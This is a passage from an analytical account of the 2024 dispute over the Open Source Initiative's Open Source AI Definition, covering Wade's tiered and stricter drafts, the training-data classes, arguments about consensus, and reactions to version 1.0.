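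When Wade withdrew the scheme, he called it a straw proposal, meant to provoke discussion and then be discarded, and said he had forgotten to label it as one. That may be true, as he had told thesteve0 that he was not convinced the solution belonged in licences. But he had labelled his June experiment as this kind of draft from the start, and he defended the September plan at length and revised it in response to questions. His reasons for dropping it suggest that the objections changed his mind.

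One practical reason was that developers would call a D- system "Open Source AI" and leave out the "D-" unless a contract made them include it. New York can make restaurants display their health grades, but the OSI had no trademark it could use to enforce a label. Wade had earlier feared that people would misuse the term anyway if the definition offered no D-, but he now answered that "we don't have to condone it".

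He had also realised that an organisation with legal worries about its dataset would not announce them, which undermined the checklist because it relied on developers explaining their reasons in public. He wrote that an exception meant for the 0.1% of cases that deserved it would also be open to the 99.9% of developers who would claim it and ask everyone to trust them. He had no data for these figures, but the risk did not depend on the exact proportion, since outsiders could not tell which developers deserved the exception.

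Another participant had persuaded him that the harm could spread beyond software. Open science, open hardware and open education all use the word "open" for work that carries the four freedoms. Wade argued that the OSI would weaken the word for all of them if it allowed a fundamental part of an AI system to stay closed. Medical models without public data could be described as made of "Open Source and Open Weights". If such systems needed a single name, he suggested one without "open" in it, such as "Fair Source AI".

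Pillay (2025) also proposed two tiers in *Open Data For Accountability*, a talk at the FOSSAsia Summit in Bangkok. Pillay suggested renaming version 1.0 the "Lesser" OSAID and writing a second version that would require developers to publish all their training data. This plan has the same weakness Wade had found in his own, because developers could leave out "Lesser" just as they could leave out "D-".

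## The stricter draft and the argument about consensus, October 2024 onward

In early October 2024 the OSI published RC1, the first of two release candidates (near-final drafts) of the OSAID. The draft now divided training data into four classes, each with its own legal limits on sharing, and the OSI wanted developers to share as much of each as the law allows. In *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, the OSI said it would make "no new features, only bug fixes" from then on. Within days Wade proposed removing two of the four classes from version 1.0.

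### The four classes of data

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defines the classes and gives the developer's duty for each:

- Open data is material that anyone may copy, keep, change and pass on. The developer must share it.
- Public data is material that others can inspect for as long as it stays available. The developer must say where to find it.
- Obtainable data is material that people can get from someone else, possibly for a fee. The developer must say where.
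- Unshareable data is material that the developer has an explainable reason to withhold, such as personal information. The developer must describe it in detail.

A developer could train on any of these and still call the system open source AI. The OSI wanted developers to describe unshareable data well enough that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

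The duty to share open data is plain in these answers but not in the definition. RC1, *The Open Source AI Definition – 1.0-RC1*, requires a detailed description of all the data and lists of the public and obtainable data. When the OSI announced RC1, it admitted that it had failed to make the duty to share clear and promised to look for better wording. In RC2 it changed "a detailed description" to "the complete description", but it did not add the duty there or in version 1.0. The definition also does not explain what "unshareable" means. A company that owned its training data and preferred not to share it could therefore argue that a description was enough, which was the abuse Wade had tried to rule out in September.

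### Wade's draft

In *Proposal to achieve consensus for the 1.0 release*, Wade, writing as quaid (2024), kept the open and public classes. He removed the obtainable and unshareable classes, which he renamed "Restricted" and "Unavailable". Under his proposal, people who wanted to admit them could keep working on the problem and bring a solution to version 1.1. He called the text "RC2-STRAW" and told readers they could change it or throw it away.

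His main argument was that the OSI could later relax a definition that turned out too strict, but could not tighten a loose one: "Once the toothpaste has left the tube, it's not going back in." Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy made the same point after the release in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). He predicted that once organisations relied on version 1.0, the OSI would find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualified.

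A defender of the OSI's plan replied that the older definitions had changed too. The Free Software Definition gained "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program, after its author realised it was necessary, and the OSD grew from nine criteria to ten. Both additions were new requirements, so tightening a definition is possible. But the defender gave no example of well-known software being disqualified as a result, whereas adding a data requirement later would disqualify some AI systems. Wade overstated the difficulty when he treated tightening as impossible, but he was probably right that it would be much harder than loosening.

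Critics of RC1 liked the draft. Shamar, who kept a list of 11 problems with RC1, thought the draft fixed seven of them but still left the phrase "substantially equivalent system" undefined. Sam Johnston, who appears in the earlier threads as Sam, wrote in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* that the draft resolved nearly all of the outstanding objections, "including mine".

Johnston would have preferred open licences for all training data. A day earlier, in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, he had explained why he would accept public data instead. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but Common Crawl cannot license those pages because it does not own their copyright. He did not accept data that people have to buy. A critic in the forum's thread on RC1 estimated that the New York Times archive alone would cost between $50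 million and $200 million, so only the very rich would be able to use their right to rebuild a model trained on it.

One participant who supported Johnston's compromise pointed out that it would not give anyone else, such as Debian, the right to redistribute the public data. The OSI also warns in its answers that links break and sources disappear. A model could therefore qualify under Wade's draft on its release day and become impossible to rebuild a few years later.

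### The OSI's reply

The defender of RC1 called Wade's change a tactical mistake that would confine open source AI to a niche. The defender argued that almost three years of debate had produced nothing better and that postponing the problem would only confuse policymakers further. Endorsements were growing, the defender said, and the OSI could not make everybody happy. Large corporations were also unhappy, because RC1 required them to release their complete training code.

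The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* makes the niche argument most fully. It argues that the data people may freely share is a tiny fraction of what a powerful system needs, though it gives no figure. It also compares withheld data to the closed parts of an operating system. The text editor GNU Emacs is open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's proprietary libraries. On this view, the OSAID sets a minimum, and anyone who wants only systems built on open data can add that requirement, much as Debian adds its own rules to the OSD.

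Johnston answered that people can still run Emacs on a Mac and verify what it does, whereas training data shapes everything a model produces. The comparison has a serious weakness, because a programmer can move Emacs to a free operating system and keep the same editor, while replacing a model's training data means training a new model. Johnston also recalled that there was little open source software when the OSD appeared, and thought a demanding definition would encourage people to create open datasets. Both this and the OSI's fear of a niche were predictions, and neither side had evidence to settle the disagreement.

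### The medical model

The two sides argued most about medicine. The OSI used the example of a model that recognises bone cancer, trained on images its makers cannot publish. Another hospital could use the code, the description and "an anonymized sample of the data" to train a similar model on its own X-rays. But version 1.0 does not require a sample, so the second hospital might not get one.

One of Wade's supporters doubted that the released weights would be much use in such a case. The supporter argued that a responsible hospital would not trust weights from strangers and would retrain the model on its own patients' data. For that it would need the code and the description, which existing open licences already covered. The defender of RC1 replied that the supporter could accept having no open source AI trained on private data, but that the OSI had never agreed to limit open source to a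 few fields.

Another participant disputed that a data requirement would shut out medicine. Researchers already publish clinical trial data, including through a US government site, and use the open ChEMBL database to build models that predict the biological activity of chemicals. These examples show that some medical AI could meet Wade's test, but they do not help a hospital whose only suitable data are patient scans it cannot share. The participant accepted that such restrictions exist.

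Confidentiality agreements and export controls stop many developers in defence and aerospace from publishing source code, even when they would like to. The participant grugnog asked whether the OSD should therefore let them call their binaries open source, and another participant answered "definitively no". If a legal obstacle does not excuse missing source code, the OSI needed to show why training data is different, and its case depended on the argument that data is not source code.

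Another supporter of Wade's approach agreed that requiring open datasets without exception could not be the final answer. Hospitals might one day train a model together without pooling their records, and prove that nobody could reconstruct the records from the model. He thought such a system should count as open source AI, and wanted the first version to be strict so that there would be time to work out the exception.

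The table applies each standard to one case, in which a hospital releases a model's code and weights on open terms and fully describes its patient data, but lawfully withholds the data.

| Standard | Date in 2024 | Result for the hospital's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wade's D- proposal | September | Open source AI with a "D-", if the hospital certifies its reasons |
| Wade's withdrawal of D- | By 8 October | Not open source AI, though its makers may say it is made of "Open Source and Open Weights" |
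| Wade's alternative draft | About 9 October | Does not qualify under version 1.0, but version 1.1 might admit it |
| OSAID 1.0 | 28 October | Open source AI |

The date of Wade's draft comes from Johnston, who wrote that it had appeared "yesterday", the same day as the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Wade had withdrawn the D- label by then, so his view of withheld data hardened between September and October.

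Wade relaxed his position on public data. Although he had just argued against allowing closed components, his draft accepted web pages and other material that developers can point to but not license. In September a model trained on such material would probably have received a D-, but under the draft it would get the full label. The draft also resolved the question of satellite images, which seems to have stumped him a few weeks earlier. He called the result "good-enough", which suggests that he was making a concession to win agreement and had not changed his mind about what "open" means.

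### How many objectors it takes

Wade had claimed in a short post on RC1 that "we have consensus" on the two classes he kept. His All Things Open article *Consensus and the Open Source AI Definition*, written around 22 October, explained what he meant by consensus. It argued that people in an open source project take part by choice and can leave if they dislike a decision. Majority rule creates losers, so a community should find out which objections would make people leave ("blockers") and resolve them together. He wrote that even one hard blocker must be resolved and that a few dozen dissenters are "a big deal". A group that cannot resolve a blocker in time should either extend its deadline or release what it agrees on and return to the rest later, and Wade recommended the latter.

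Wade was milder about the OSI than many of its critics. Some of them thought Meta had used the co-design process, in which volunteers from different groups helped write the definition, to keep training data out of the requirements. Wade called co-design reasonable, admitted he had little experience of it, and trusted the facilitators to treat all voices equally. But he objected that the OSI also had to respect rough consensus, which he called the standard way to make decisions in open source. He gave the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, as an example.

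The IETF's own guidance supports only part of this. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. The chair of a working group can declare rough consensus once the group has truly considered an objection and has good reasons to go ahead anyway. Otherwise, one stubborn person could block any decision by objecting. The number of people on each side does not decide the matter. A hundred supporters do not make a consensus if five people have raised a real problem that nobody has answered, but once the group has answered a point properly, it can go ahead even if a hundred people repeat it.

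A few dozen dissenters may be a reason to look again, but under RFC 7282 neither their number nor their willingness to leave settles whether there is consensus. Wade's rule is closer to the one he knew from the CentOS board, where a single objection could stop an ordinary proposal.

The OSI also does poorly on this test. It had given reasons for its position on training data, and a chair might fairly have ruled that the group had considered that objection. But nobody answered Shamar's question about what "substantially equivalent" means, and the phrase went into version 1.0 unexplained. The OSI also measured support by counting supporters, which RFC 7282 warns against. Its document *The Open Source AI Definition Process* required the stable version to have endorsements from at least five representatives of each stakeholder group, but set no corresponding test for objections. The defender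 of RC1 likewise pointed to its growing list of endorsers before declaring, "We can close this thread."

The IETF's method applies only partly to the OSAID dispute. Resnick was writing about engineering, where a group can often show whether a design will work. Much of the dispute was about what the word "open" ought to mean, and no technical answer would satisfy people who disagreed about that.

Wade's idea of releasing "what's agreed upon" would also have favored one side. Nearly everyone could accept that a system trained on open data deserved the label, but they disagreed about which other systems did. Leaving obtainable and unshareable data for later would have given the strict side what it wanted for as long as version 1.0 lasted, and the hospital would have gone without the label in the meantime. Wade's better justification was that the OSI could correct a definition that was too narrow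 more easily than one that was too broad. Extending the deadline would have been fairer to both sides, as would Kühn's idea of publishing the text as recommendations until people understood the technology better.

### Version 1.0 and its critics

The OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 with all four classes of data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) found no material difference from RC1. The launch list in the OSI's report on the process has 13 individuals and 21 organisations, including Mozilla, SUSE and Bloomberg. The individuals include Victor Lu, who had reviewed Grok with Wade, but not Wade himself. The list's headings differ from the six stakeholder groups, so it does not show whether the OSI reached its target of five endorsements from each group.

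Ayah Bdeir, a supporter of the definition who led AI strategy at Mozilla, told BigDATAwire (2024) that its data requirements went beyond what many supposedly open models offered. She seemed to accept, though, that leaving out the full training data was a concession.

The day after the release, OSI board members took questions at the All Things Open conference. Brockmeier (2024) reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* that one of them, Thierry Carrez, was "very sympathetic" to the dissenters. Another, Pamela Chestek, said that everyone agreed on the principles and that the implementation was the part "we know is going to change". A third called the definition stable but not permanent. So the board, like Wade, expected later versions, but it chose to start from the looser text.

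The OSI conceded in its own report that the pace had "occasionally hindered consensus building". It recommended a longer timetable for future projects and better ways to handle divergent opinions. The longer timetable is similar to the other option in Wade's article, extending the deadline, although the report does not link the recommendation to him.

Johnston gave up on the compromise. He started a petition, reported in Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data*, to have version 1.9 of the OSD alone define open source. Under its terms, a new definition would be recognised only with "clear community consensus" reached through an open process. By that standard, even Wade's draft, which Johnston had praised in October, would have needed much wider support. Kühn also wanted the OSI to repeal the definition, and said he would run for its board on that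 issue alone.

A Debian proposal would have declared that AI models released without their training data or program do not meet the project's free software guidelines. M. Zhou withdrew it in May 2025 because the community was "underprepared" to vote. When asked about a new proposal, Zhou replied that it would not happen soon (*Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025).

Two prominent critics had not changed their minds by the definition's first anniversary. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, told FOSS Force that a second definition had undermined the first, and that her organisation avoided the term "open source AI" wherever it could. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, said most AI vendors, especially Meta, did not accept the OSI's authority. He added that companies still described closed systems as open, the problem the OSI had set out to solve.

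Some evidence suggests that developers use the word "open" loosely. *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025) examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Nearly 60 per cent of those labelled "open" had no licence, so users could not tell what they were allowed to do. Some companies' own licences borrowed the language of the four freedoms but restricted use. Toscano did not set out to judge the OSAID, and the figures cannot show whether Wade's stricter text would have done better. Developers who do not choose a licence are unlikely to have consulted either version.

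The OSI planned to consider revisions every quarter, but *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is still the version on its website in 2026, and there is no sign of a version 1.1. Wade's article for All Things Open is his last known public statement on the subject.
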